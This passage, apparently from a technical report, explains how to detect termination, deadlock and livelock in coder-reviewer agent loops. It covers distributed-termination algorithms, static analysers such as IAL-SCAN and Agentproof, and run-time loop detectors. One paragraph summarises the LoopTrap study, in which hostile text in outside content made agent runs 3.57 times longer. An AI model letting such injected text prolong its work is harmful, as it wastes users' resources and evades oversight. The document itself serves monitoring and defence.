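| 5. The tester sends the tests while the reviewer is reading. The reviewer signals the tester, and the tester signals the planner | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
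| 6. The reviewer sends the coder a rejection. The coder signals the reviewer, and the reviewer signals the coder | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. The coder sends a revised draft | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. The reviewer records its acceptance and signals the coder, the coder signals the planner, and the planner signals the harness | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harness can't receive its signal before the work has stopped. The agents that still owe a signal to a parent form a tree with the harness at its root, and an agent can leave the tree only when it has no children. The planner therefore leaves last, when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. Dijkstra and Scholten also prove that the signal always arrives once the work has stopped. The method requires one signal for every message. TLA+'s *EWD687a* (2021) models the method and includes an animation for four processes.

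The signal never comes if the agents are in a livelock. Dijkstra and Scholten assume that every agent sends a finite number of messages, which rules out livelock. If the reviewer keeps rejecting, steps 6 and 7 repeat, adding two messages and two signals each time. After a hundred rejections there are 205 messages and 202 signals, but the values in the last three columns are still 1, 1 and 1, as they were after the first rejection. They would be the same during a slow run that was about to succeed.

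The method does detect deadlocks. Suppose that in step 7 the coder sends a question instead of a revised draft, and the coder and the reviewer then wait for each other. Both are idle, so the signals travel back as in step 8, and the harness receives its signal after seven messages and seven signals, as in the successful run.

The signal therefore means only that all activity has stopped. When it arrives, the harness should check whether the reviewer accepted the work or someone escalated the case. If neither happened, it should escalate the case itself. This check adds almost no overhead and catches a failure that a limit on attempts would miss.

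Some current tools end a run when all agents go quiet. LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents, works in rounds. In each round, it activates every agent that has received an update and waits for all of them to finish. According to Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think*, the rounds continue until no agent is active. Under that rule alone, a coder and a reviewer in a livelock would never stop, because each rejection activates the coder again. A deadlocked pair would stop at once, and the harness could wrongly record that as success.

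### Weights and snapshots

In 1989 Shing-Tsaan Huang published a method that uses weights instead of a signal for every message. The harness starts with a weight of 1. Each sender puts part of its weight, say half, into every message, and an agent that becomes idle returns its remaining weight to the harness. When the harness is idle and has a weight of 1 again, every other agent must be idle and no message is in transit, because an active agent or a message in transit would still hold some of the weight.

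In a livelock, the harness's weight would be 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and would never reach 1 if the software stored exact fractions. With ordinary double-precision numbers, the total would round up to 1 after 54 messages, and the harness would wrongly report that the run had finished.

Chandy and Lamport's method records a snapshot of the whole system while it runs. Checking the agents one after another is unreliable, because an observer might find the reviewer idle and then the coder idle while the coder's draft was in transit between them. In Chandy and Lamport's method, each process records its own state and then sends a special message, called a marker, along every outgoing channel before it sends anything else. A process that receives a marker records its state if it hasn't already. It also records any messages that arrive on a channel after it has recorded its state but before that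 channel's marker. The coder's draft reaches the reviewer in that interval, so the snapshot includes it as a message in transit.

The system may never have been in exactly the recorded state. But Chandy and Lamport prove that it could have reached that state from the state in which recording began, and could then have reached the state in which recording ended. This is enough to detect any stable property, meaning one that stays true once it becomes true. If the recorded state shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when recording ends. If it doesn't, the system was not deadlocked when recording began, though it may have deadlocked since.

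As well as silence, Chandy and Lamport's snapshot method can detect that a system has stopped doing useful work and begun to cycle "endlessly and uselessly", provided someone supplies a test that recognises this from a single state. The database debate has such a test, which checks whether all three agents hold different answers. If they do, their rule only passes the answers around, so they will hold different answers forever, and one snapshot is enough to prove it. If each agent tosses a coin before changing its answer, the property is no longer stable, and a snapshot can't prove that the agents will never agree. For a coder and a reviewer built on language models, nobody has a test that can recognise with certainty, from a single state, that their loop will never end.

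All three methods also assume that messages arrive and that agents keep working. Dijkstra and Scholten require only that an agent not be "infinitely lazy", but a crashed agent fails even that condition. If the reviewer crashes while reading the draft, it never sends its signal, and the harness's count stays at 1, as it would in a livelock. Huang's weight would stay below 1, and a snapshot would never be complete. A harness that used only these methods would wait forever, so it also needs a clock.

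## Can an unbounded loop be found before the system runs?

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can find some unbounded loops before the agents start running. A time limit can stop a loop only after it has begun to cost money. Static analysis can often show whether anything besides the language model's output would end the exchange, though it can't predict that output.

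### Loops without a "while"

General-purpose analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep search code for known patterns of error. They miss many agent loops because programmers often write these loops without loop statements. For example, a program that uses LangGraph to connect the coder and the reviewer registers a function for each agent, adds an edge from the coder to the reviewer, and adds a conditional edge from the reviewer to either the coder or the end. The code contains no "while" or "for", and neither function calls the other. The repetition happens when LangGraph follows the edges, so an analyser can find it only if it has a model of what LangGraph's functions do.

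Hou and colleagues built IAL-SCAN to find unbounded loops in Python programs that use any of eight agent frameworks. One of the projects they scanned, LiteRAG, has a planner that requests a plan from a language model and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and repeats the request. It also repeats the request when a plan is rejected, because the rejection sets a variable called *success* back to false. The code has no limit on attempts, time or tokens, so the requests continue for as long as the model returns malformed plans.

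IAL-SCAN first translates a project into an intermediate representation, a list of facts in the same form whichever framework the programmer used. The facts record what controls each repetition, which steps call a model or a tool, what data grows from round to round, and any limits and exits. In LiteRAG, the "while" loops are controllers and the request for a plan is a costly call. In the LangGraph version of the coder and the reviewer, the controller would be the conditional edge.

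The tool then connects these facts in a dependence graph, where an arrow means that one step can lead to another through a function call, a framework's edge, a handoff or a retry after an error. It searches the graph for strongly connected components, which are groups of steps in which every step can reach every other. Any repetition must lie inside such a group, because a run that returns to a step has followed a path from that step back to itself.

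Most of these groups are harmless, since agents are supposed to repeat things. IAL-SCAN therefore identifies what determines whether each loop continues: a fixed condition in the code, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, outside data, or a mixture. It doesn't count an exit that depends on the model's output as a limit. LiteRAG's loop, for example, exits when the model produces an acceptable plan, which may never happen. IAL-SCAN reports any loop that can keep making costly calls or adding data without an effective limit on the repeated path.

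### A limit in the wrong place

A program can loop forever if it limits the turns in each attempt but not the number of attempts. Suppose the coder may take at most 20 turns each time the harness calls it. When the reviewer rejects the result, the harness calls the coder again and the count restarts at zero. After 500 rejections, the coder may have taken 10,000 turns without exceeding its limit. A limit of ten on the outer loop would hold the total to 200 turns, and a budget for the whole run would also work.

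Visible exits can be misleading in the same way. In a project called bisheng, a "break" statement ends an inner loop over the model's tool requests, but the outer loop continues for as long as the model keeps producing tool requests. A programmer skimming the code could easily assume that the "break" ends the outer loop too.

### What the scan found

The 6,549 repositories contained 33.4 million lines of Python. IAL-SCAN's fixed rules produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then read the relevant code for each candidate and could dismiss candidates but not add any. This left 74 alerts. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%.

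| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

The retries are the closest to a generator–verifier loop, since an error from a parser or validator often makes the model try again. An assistant published by NVIDIA, in the tool-call group, handles an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and asking the model again, so each failure makes the next request longer.

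"Confirmed" means that two researchers read the code and found no effective limit. It doesn't mean that anyone saw the program loop endlessly. LiteRAG's planner, for example, could run for years without trouble if the model reliably returned a valid plan on its second try.

In all six false alarms, the loop had a limit that IAL-SCAN failed to trace. For example, one supervisor agent relied on a default limit of three iterations, and two workflows set their limits outside the loop body.

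Hou and colleagues also removed parts of the tool one at a time and reran it on the 264 projects:

| Version of IAL-SCAN | Candidates | Alerts | Confirmed failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without its models of the frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the test that agents are involved | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the check for limits | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
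| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the language model's review | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

Knowledge of the frameworks clearly matters, because without it false alarms rise from 6 to 215. The drops from 68 confirmed failures to about 60 are much weaker evidence, because the language model's judgments varied enough for three identical runs of the complete version to find 68, 64 and 60. The check for limits also does less than its place in the design suggests. Removing it added only 25 candidates, while the language model dismissed 266, so the model seems to recognise many of the safe loops itself.

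Asking a language model to do the whole job worked less well. Codex, also using GPT-5.5, found 50 of the 68 failures but raised 140 alerts and used about 34 times as many tokens per project. A simpler program that gave the model one file at a time found 23 failures and raised 183 alerts. Both had only three minutes per project, and Codex ran out of time or failed on 75 of the 264 projects. A current coding agent with more time would probably do considerably better.

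The comparison also favours IAL-SCAN because the 68 failures were the ones it had already found. When Hou and colleagues reviewed the other methods' extra alerts, they confirmed seven failures that IAL-SCAN had missed, including handwritten tool loops and conversations without an effective turn limit. They looked for misses only in the 264 projects where IAL-SCAN had found a candidate, not in the other 6,285, so the share of unbounded loops that the tool catches is unknown.

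### Checking the configuration file

Many projects describe their agents partly in configuration files, which are easier to check than code. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for agents and uses its rules to derive checks for these files. A proof checker has verified the language's main theorems, including a version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' result that a step limit ends any loop in which every call ends. Among 835 configurations from GitHub, Liu's tool found 88 with no way to finish that it could recognise and 95 with a step limit but no tool for finishing normally. It also treats a group chat as an error if the file sets neither a turn limit nor a message that ends the conversation.

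Liu reports that 94.1% of the configurations are "structurally incomplete", but this figure is little evidence of endless loops. Most of the missing items are prompts and tools, which the accompanying Python code often supplies. When Liu checked 50 reported errors by hand, only 27 were real, a precision of 54%. Reading the Python code as well raised precision to 96% on that sample and 100% on a sample of 175. But for the files in the larger sample that used CrewAI, another agent framework, Liu relied on general knowledge of how CrewAI works instead of inspecting each project.

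The tool's severity levels are also backwards for anyone worried about endless loops. It gives a warning for a file with only a step limit, because the limit cuts the agent off before it has finished. It gives a milder notice for a chat in AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, if the chat ends when an agent writes an agreed phrase. But the step limit is certain to end the loop as long as each call returns, while the phrase works only if an agent writes it.

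### Following the arrows backwards

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks the graph of a workflow. It extracts the steps and permitted transitions from programs written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit, so users don't have to describe them by hand. For an email-sorting workflow with eight steps, the equivalent description for Spin takes about 60 handwritten lines.

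To find livelocks, Agentproof follows every arrow backwards from the exits and marks each step that has a path to one. It then follows the arrows forwards from the start. If it reaches an unmarked step, a run can enter that step but can't reach an exit from it. In one example, several agents brainstormed in a fixed order, and the last handed the turn back to the first. No arrow led out of the loop, so Agentproof flagged all the agents. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

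Agentproof also has a test for human involvement. The basic version passes if the workflow contains a human step anywhere. In LangGraph programs, the tool identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss one called "manager_approval" and might accept one called "humanise_text". A stricter version removes all human steps from the graph and checks that no run can still reach a sensitive action, such as deleting an account. But a workflow could pass even this version and still let the coder and the reviewer loop forever, because their loop never reaches the sensitive action.

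Xavier and colleagues used a tool to check 18 workflows and found that five had structural defects and ten had no human step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* repeats these results as 27% and 55%, but the percentages don't show how common such defects are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes on purpose. The results show only that the tool can find those mistakes. Some of the ten workflows without a human step also did low-risk work that arguably didn't need one.

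### An exit that a run can reach and one it must reach

The coder and the reviewer pass Agentproof's livelock test because every step has a path to the exit. An arrow leads from the coder to the reviewer, and another leads from the reviewer to the exit if it accepts. But on the account-closing ticket, the reviewer never correctly accepts, so the run never takes that path.

The test establishes that a run can always still reach an exit, but not that it eventually will, which a guarantee of termination requires. In temporal logic, the test establishes ∀G∃F *exit*, which means that at every point on every path, some continuation leads to an exit. Guaranteed termination is ∀F *exit*, which means that every path eventually reaches an exit.

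| Harness | Can a run always still reach an end? | Must it reach one? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns and no arrow leads out | No | No |
| The run ends only if the reviewer accepts | Yes | No |
| The reviewer may also call a person if it chooses | Yes | No |
| The harness calls a person after ten rejections | Yes | Yes, if every call ends |

Agentproof's livelock test gives the last three harnesses the same result, although only the last is safe. It can also give false alarms. Its graph cannot represent a turn limit, so the test would probably flag a brainstorming session that the harness stops after ten turns.

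Agentproof can also check rules with deadlines, such as requiring the harness to close a ticket within 40 steps of opening it. The second and third harnesses in the table correctly fail this rule, because a run can stay in the cycle for more than 40 steps. The fourth fails wrongly, because Agentproof lets a run take any conditional arrow at any time and doesn't count rejections, so it explores an eleventh attempt that the real harness would never allow. To tell these harnesses apart, an analyser has to track the counter, as a proof with a ranking function does.

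### The same gap in office work

Researchers studied this distinction in business processes long before anyone connected language models. A workflow net represents a process as a set of conditions and the tasks that lead from one to the next, with tokens marking how far each case has got. In *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues call a net sound if it meets three requirements. A case must be able to reach the end from every state it can get into. No unfinished work may remain elsewhere in the net when it gets there. Every task must be possible in at least one run.

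Their opening example closely resembles a generator–verifier loop. A company processes a customer's complaint and may then check the result. If the check fails, staff process the complaint again, repeating until the result passes or needs no check. The net is sound, even though one complaint could loop forever.

van der Aalst and colleagues recognise this gap and close it with an assumption: in every infinite run, each task happens infinitely often. This is stronger than the usual definition of strong fairness, and it means that the check must eventually pass. They consider it reasonable because people, applications or outside parties make the choices, and without it every process containing a loop would count as unsound. For clerks handling complaints, that is a sensible simplification. For a reviewer with a fixed misunderstanding, the assumption is false, and a proof of soundness then gives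 no assurance that the loop will end.

Even this weaker property can be hard to check. A process can be safe when it runs one case but deadlock when it runs two at once, because the cases take each other's tokens. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) proves that deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the net. Agentproof is fast because its graph follows one step at a time and ignores how parallel tasks combine.

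If a task can also cancel other work by clearing all tokens from part of the net, no algorithm can decide soundness in every case. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) completed this result for the standard versions of soundness, and its proof needs only four such tasks. A harness that discards all pending work after a failed review has this feature. A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the number of pending messages and tasks, which gives the net a finite number of states.

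Structural checks are still worth running, even if they find few errors, because they take a fraction of a second. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 business process models in which at least 10% had errors such as deadlocks. Agent workflows may have fewer. *Lean4Agent* (2026) argues that advanced language models now seldom make structural mistakes, and that a well-formed graph gives only limited assurance that the work is correct.

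### What the code does not contain

Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the permitted transitions during a run. The harness would need to repeat the check after each change, because a check of the original graph doesn't cover the new one.

A more basic limitation is that two agents can follow every declared path and still make no progress, which is why IAL-SCAN leaves such cases out. If the harness allows a thousand attempts, the coder and the reviewer can alternate between the same two versions a thousand times, and the analyser would correctly report that the loop has a limit. The harness's code is the same for the account-closing ticket as for an ordinary one that the coder finishes on the second attempt. The contradiction is in the ticket's text, which may not have been written yet when the analyser checks the code.

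## What signs show that a running loop has stopped making progress?

A contradiction in a ticket isn't visible in the harness's code, so a detector for this kind of livelock has to examine the run. A run-time detector is a rule that the harness applies to the run's record after each step, raising an alarm if the record matches some pattern. No pattern can prove that the next attempt will fail, so any useful rule will sometimes interrupt a healthy run or miss a stuck one.

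### Eight rounds of the account-closing ticket

The example below applies several rules to the same run to show how differently they behave. Suppose the account-closing program has twelve tests, and the coder's first version has three ordinary bugs as well as the conflict between privacy and the audit log. Each letter stands for one exact version of the program. The last column is an invented but plausible measure of how much the meaning changed since the previous version, where 0 is no change.

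| Round | Version submitted | Failing tests | Requirement the reviewer cites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, which logs the name | 4 | Privacy | – |
| 2 | B, which omits the name | 2 | Audit log | 0.14 |
| 3 | C, which logs the name | 1 | Privacy | 0.08 |
| 4 | D, which omits the name | 1 | Audit log | 0.02 |
| 5 | C with one new comment | 1 | Privacy | 0.02 |
| 6 | D | 1 | Audit log | 0.02 |
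| 7 | C | 1 | Privacy | 0.02 |
| 8 | D | 1 | Audit log | 0.02 |

The reviewer words each objection differently, and the coder writes new reasoning for each version. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | First alarm |
|---|---|
| The same version five times in a row | Never |
| The same version three times in total | Round 8 |
| Two exact versions alternating for six rounds | Not within eight rounds |
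| A version identical to any earlier one | Round 6 |
| A version identical to any earlier one, ignoring comments | Round 5 |
| A change below 0.06 twice in a row | Round 5 |
| The same requirement cited three times, with another in between | Round 5 |
| No new low in failing tests for three rounds | Round 6 |
| A model reports three rounds without progress | Round 6 at best, possibly never |

### Repeated and alternating actions

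The rules that need the least computation look for identical actions. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, checks for repeated tool calls and repeated text, and occasionally queries a model (Google, 2025). Another agent copies the first check in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which triggers at five identical calls in a row. This catches an agent that keeps opening the same missing file. It ignores the normal cycle of reading, editing and testing because that cycle never makes the same call twice in a row. For the same reason, it would miss a loop that alternates between two versions.

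A count over a longer window would catch the alternation. LoopGuard, a monitoring tool for coding agents, fires when the same call appears three times in the recent history. But the coder probably also runs the same test command in every round, so this rule could fire in round 3 of a healthy run. A reply in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro* suggests combining the tool, its arguments and the current version of the work into one fingerprint. Running the tests on changed code then doesn't count as a repeat.

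OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a more elaborate detector that is on by default. According to OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, it looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result at least four times
- the same action ending in an error at least three times
- at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
- two different pairs of action and result that alternate for at least six cycles
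- repeated errors from a full context window

OpenHands' detector would probably miss a loop between the coder and the reviewer. When it compares two actions, it includes the agent's stated reasoning, so new reasoning prevents a match even if the code is identical. It also examines only what has happened since the last user message, so if the harness delivers each rejection to the coder as a user message, the history starts again every round. OpenHands once had a setting for unattended runs that made the detector check the whole history. Gemini CLI's detector also resets with each new prompt. Resetting makes much less sense when the prompts come from another agent, because a new prompt no longer shows that a person is watching.

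Rules that detect alternation can also be too sensitive. The package documented in *Module loop_detector* raises an alarm when two tools alternate for four cycles. A generator and a verifier alternate by design. If the harness calls each as a tool, a rule that compares only tool names would fire in round 4 of every run.

### Fingerprints of the work

The agents can produce the same program again even when their messages seldom repeat word for word. The harness can detect this by storing a hash of the program after each attempt and comparing it with all the earlier ones. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and different files almost never share one. The check takes a fraction of a second and requires no model calls.

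Comparing only the latest versions can miss a loop that alternates between earlier ones. zeptoclaw, for example, hashes the contents of a screen and raises an alarm when the same screen appears three times in a row, so an agent that switches back and forth between two screens would never trigger it.

A single new comment also changes the hash, which is why the exact comparison misses round 5. The harness can remove comments and standardise the formatting first, but it can't remove every irrelevant difference. If the coder renames a variable each time, no two versions will match. Hashing the results helps here. *Module loop_detector* includes a rule for a tool that returns the same result five times for different arguments. That rule would catch a coder who keeps renaming the exchange-rate variable without correcting the rate, provided the test output contains no times or other details that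 change on every run. OpenClaw, another open-source agent, ignores such details when it compares results.

A matching hash can be harmless. A good programmer who tries an idea and finds it worse will often restore the earlier version before trying something else. One return to an old version should therefore count less than two as evidence that the loop has stopped making progress.

### Drafts that stop changing

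Prose rarely repeats exactly, so a detector for written work needs a looser comparison. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, uses a small model to turn each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If *e*ₜ is the embedding of draft *t*, the change since the previous draft is

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁),

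where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. The loop stops when *d*ₜ stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. The embedding model runs locally, so the check uses no paid tokens.

Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. A writer drafted an answer and a critic commented on it, both using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Shrivastava generated six rounds for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so chance differences between drafts couldn't favour one rule over another. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

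| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| When the draft stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| When the draft stops changing, its score stops rising or the critic approves | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| After three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
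| After one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| At the best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The embedding rule saved 38% of the tokens at about the same quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. But a plain limit of three rounds saved more, and the first draft scored higher than either. About 80% of changes were below 0.06, so the rule behaved much like a fixed limit of four rounds. HotpotQA's answers are short, and most of the revising seems to have been padding. For example, the answer to whether cypress and ajuga are both genera grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds.

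Adding the quality score made the loop shorter but more than doubled its cost, because the harness had to run the judge in every round. Each round cost nearly six times as much as in the plain six-round loop. Running an expensive detector can easily waste more money than letting the loop continue.

The last row shows what Shrivastava calls an oracle, which picks the highest-scoring of the six drafts. Its advantage suggests that many runs produce a better draft than the one they return, but part of that advantage comes from random variation in the judge's scores. Even if all six drafts were equally good, the highest score would be above average. Having a second judge score the chosen drafts would give a fairer estimate.

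For the coder and the reviewer, the embedding rule fires in round 5 because versions C and D differ by only a line or two. But a small change in meaning can still matter, since deleting one line may fix a program. The rule would also miss a loop that alternates between two very different designs, such as keeping the log in the database and writing it to a separate file. Comparing each draft with the one two rounds earlier would catch that case.

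### Objections that return

The reviewer's objections are more informative about this loop than the coder's versions. If the harness requires the reviewer to name the requirement behind each rejection, which adds a few tokens per round, software can count the rejections for each requirement. Without these labels, software can compare the text of the objections, but this only works if the wording stays the same, as with a compiler's error messages, and fails when a reviewer rewords its objections.

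When the verifier repeats an objection once, that is weak evidence of a loop, since one fix often undoes another. It is stronger evidence if the verifier raises the objection a third time, having cited another requirement in between. This pattern is also more useful to a person than the other alarms because it shows which two requirements may conflict.

The rule misses a reviewer that invents a new objection each round, and one that repeats the same mistaken objection without interruption. A harness could also count uninterrupted repeats, but then it would fire even when the coder was about to meet a difficult requirement.

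### Measures of what remains

A progress measure is a quantity, calculated from the work itself, that must change if the task is advancing. The number of failing tests is the obvious choice for software, and it takes no extra work to collect if the verifier already runs the tests. In the eight rounds above, this number falls from four to one and then stays there. A rule that allows three rounds without a new low flags the loop in round 6.

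A loop can also be stuck while its number keeps falling. The page that could never load within 50 milliseconds still became faster with every version, so a rule that waits for new lows to stop would never fire. Counting only substantial improvements would catch this, but somebody has to decide what is substantial. The coder must also be unable to alter the measure, since it could reduce the number of failures by deleting a test. Some work, such as the museum website that improved suddenly in its tenth round, has no suitable measure.

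Several tools measure activity. LoopGuard has a rule for an agent that uses tokens for ten minutes without modifying a file. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch* treats an agent as making progress whenever its session log grows. These rules can detect a frozen process, but not a livelock in which the coder modifies the program in every round and both agents keep adding to the log.

### Asking a model whether the team is stuck

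A model can recognise a pattern that nobody wrote a rule for. In Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that Microsoft's researchers published in 2024, a manager agent directs the others and checks for loops every round. It keeps a task ledger, which contains the facts, the plan and some educated guesses, and a progress ledger. According to the blogger pratikdhanave, the manager records in the progress ledger whether the task is complete, whether the team is looping, and who should speak next.

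Agent Framework, Microsoft's current toolkit for building agents, continues this design. Its standard manager is based on Magentic-One and uses the prompts from the original paper. The manager's answers update a stall counter, whose limit Microsoft described in earlier documentation as the maximum number of rounds without progress. When the team stops making progress, the manager can reset the run and write a new plan. In an example published in July, Microsoft (2026) sets the limit at three stalls and allows at most two resets and ten rounds overall.

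On the account-closing ticket, whether the manager reports a stall depends on what it counts as progress. It might notice in round 4 that the coder keeps removing the name from the log and putting it back, and report a stall in every round from then until it reaches the limit in round 6. Or it might count fixing the latest complaint as progress and never report a stall, because the coder does that every time. A new plan starts from the same ticket, so resetting helps only if the manager notices the contradiction while writing the new plan.

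The manager also has to answer in a format the software can read. In *Microsoft Agent Framework の Magentic を頑張って動かしてみた*, a Japanese developer tried Magentic with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The manager's control messages were unreliable, and the run stopped with an error before producing a result.

Gemini CLI saves money by asking a model to check for loops only in long runs. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) set the first check at turn 40 and the default interval between checks at 10 turns. If the coder needed five turns per round, the first check would come in round 8. If each rejection arrived as a new prompt, the turn count would restart each time and the check would never happen.

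### A rule for one known trap

Designers who know how an exchange goes wrong can write a rule for that case. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro try to get a meeting with a simulated investment executive. Fixed text patterns determined whether the executive agreed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only worded the replies. There were 30 runs in six configurations.

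In half of the runs, the executive insisted by the third message that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement. Their instructions forbade this, so they declined and the negotiation stalled. Nakatsu and Wang call this a deadlock, although both sides could have gone on talking. Their detector fires when the executive's reply contains the link and the agents' last message doesn't repeat it. It fired in all 15 runs. In ten of them, the harness then deleted the agents' conversation history and sent a prewritten message, and the agents got the meeting every time. They didn't get it in any of the five runs without this recovery step.

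The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The harness ended those five runs as soon as the detector fired, so the agents had no chance to escape on their own. Nakatsu and Wang also knew the executive's rules and had written the recovery message to satisfy them. Since every run with this detector contained the trap, the experiment can't measure false alarms.

A smaller result favors using code rather than a model to check conditions that a designer can state exactly. In five of the ten runs with recovery, the harness first asked a model to write the message. The model that reviewed these messages approved four, but a simple text check rejected all five, and the harness sent the prewritten message instead. The text check was stricter than the executive's own rules, so some of the rejected messages might have worked.

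### Slow work that looks like a loop

Legitimate work is often repetitive. According to SandyTao520, Gemini CLI's model check had been flagging tasks such as adding a header to many files. The checking model received only the recent turns, without the user's request, so it couldn't identify the repetition as intentional. It also had no instruction to compare arguments, so calls to the same tool on different files looked like repeats. SandyTao520 gave the model the user's request, instructed it to compare file paths and contents, and made the checks less frequent. The checks had previously started at turn 30 and recurred every three turns by default.

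The frequency of checks matters because each one can raise a false alarm. Suppose each check wrongly flags a healthy run 2% of the time, independently of the others. In a task of 100 turns, the old default schedule would run up to 24 checks, with a 38% chance of at least one false alarm. The new one would run up to seven, with a 13% chance. The real improvement may be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a task in one check will probably misunderstand it in later ones.

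Other users have also reported false alarms from loop detection. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom describes a single slow search through a large directory that made Gemini CLI warn of a potential loop. An error about "unrecoverable agent model looping" stopped runs for users of Cursor, a code editor. A reply in the forum thread *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledges that the detector can fire wrongly on long tasks with many changes.

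False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the detector is fairly accurate, because most runs aren't stuck. If 20 of 1,000 runs are stuck, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the healthy runs will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Stopping the run at every alarm would do more harm than good if healthy runs are valuable.

In *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, aishaneeshah changed Gemini CLI so that the first detection sends the model a warning that describes the suspected loop and asks it to reconsider its approach. A second detection within the same prompt stops the run, even if it comes from a different check. Limiting the warnings is important because an endlessly repeated warning can become part of the loop, as the reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro* points out.

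Some projects let users turn off the less reliable checks. OpenClaw's detector for repeated tool calls is off by default. he-yufeng (2026) wrote a change to Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, that always stops a run of identical calls but lets users disable the rules that involve more guesswork. According to code comments in koda_core, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection, but this is another developer's description and may be out of date.

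A second example shows which signs are specific to the contradictory ticket. Suppose the first three rounds go as before, but the last failing test concerns a rounding error. The coder changes one line each round and fixes the error in round 7. The embedding rule would raise a false alarm in round 5, and the failing-test rule would raise one in round 6. The coder would never resubmit an earlier version, and after round 3 the reviewer would cite only the rounding requirement. A harness that required both a repeated version and test results that had stopped improving would not flag this run, and would still catch the original loop in round 6. It would miss a stuck coder that never submits the same version twice.

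### Why an agent's own sense of completion is a weak sign

If the coder decided when to stop, it could honestly report success in any round after the first, because each version fixes the fault the reviewer last cited. A critic can make the opposite mistake and keep a run going when more rounds don't improve the work. In Shrivastava's experiment, waiting for the critic's approval never ended a run early, although the first drafts scored at least as well as the sixth.

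A monitor can measure a model's uncertainty instead of asking for its opinion. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested this in a game in which agents share clues to identify a culprit. Any agent able to make an accusation can end the game with one, even if it is unsure. The monitor uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible choices to estimate whether the game will succeed, and restarts the conversation if success seems unlikely. This improved results by up to 17.4% in the game and up to 20% in a simulation of shared fishing grounds. The monitor needs past runs with known outcomes to learn from, and the models tested are now old. It also might not help with the account-closing ticket, where the coder could be quite certain about every fix.

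An agent also judges whether it has finished based on the text it reads, some of which may be hostile. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile text in outside content made runs 3.57 times longer on average across eight agents. The study used simulated tools, so the figure measures steps, not actual bills. Hostile text had less effect on tasks with objective completion criteria, such as mathematical problems, than on open-ended ones.

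Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness to using the same model to read the outside content and judge whether the task is finished. A model that checks for loops has this weakness too if it reads the same conversation. Using a hash or a count of failing tests avoids the problem, as long as the agents can't change the software that calculates it.

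## What can a watchdog outside the agents enforce?

A watchdog is a separate process that intervenes when an expected signal does not arrive in time. Unlike a detector inside the harness, it keeps working when the harness freezes, and it can stop a run instead of only raising an alarm.

The idea comes from hardware. Many of the small computers in cars, medical devices and spacecraft contain a watchdog timer, which has its own clock and counts down from a fixed value. The main program must reset the timer before it reaches zero. If the program hangs and stops doing so, the timer restarts the computer. The timer works without any information about what went wrong.

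### A timer that a stuck pair keeps resetting

If a watchdog expects a message from the coder or the reviewer at least every ten minutes, and each of their rounds takes five, it would catch a deadlock. It would miss the loop on the account-closing ticket, because the two agents would reset the timer in every round. Some hardware timers also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault. A rule like that might have caught the accounting agent, which made four calls a second, but it wouldn't catch the coder and the reviewer, which work at a normal speed.

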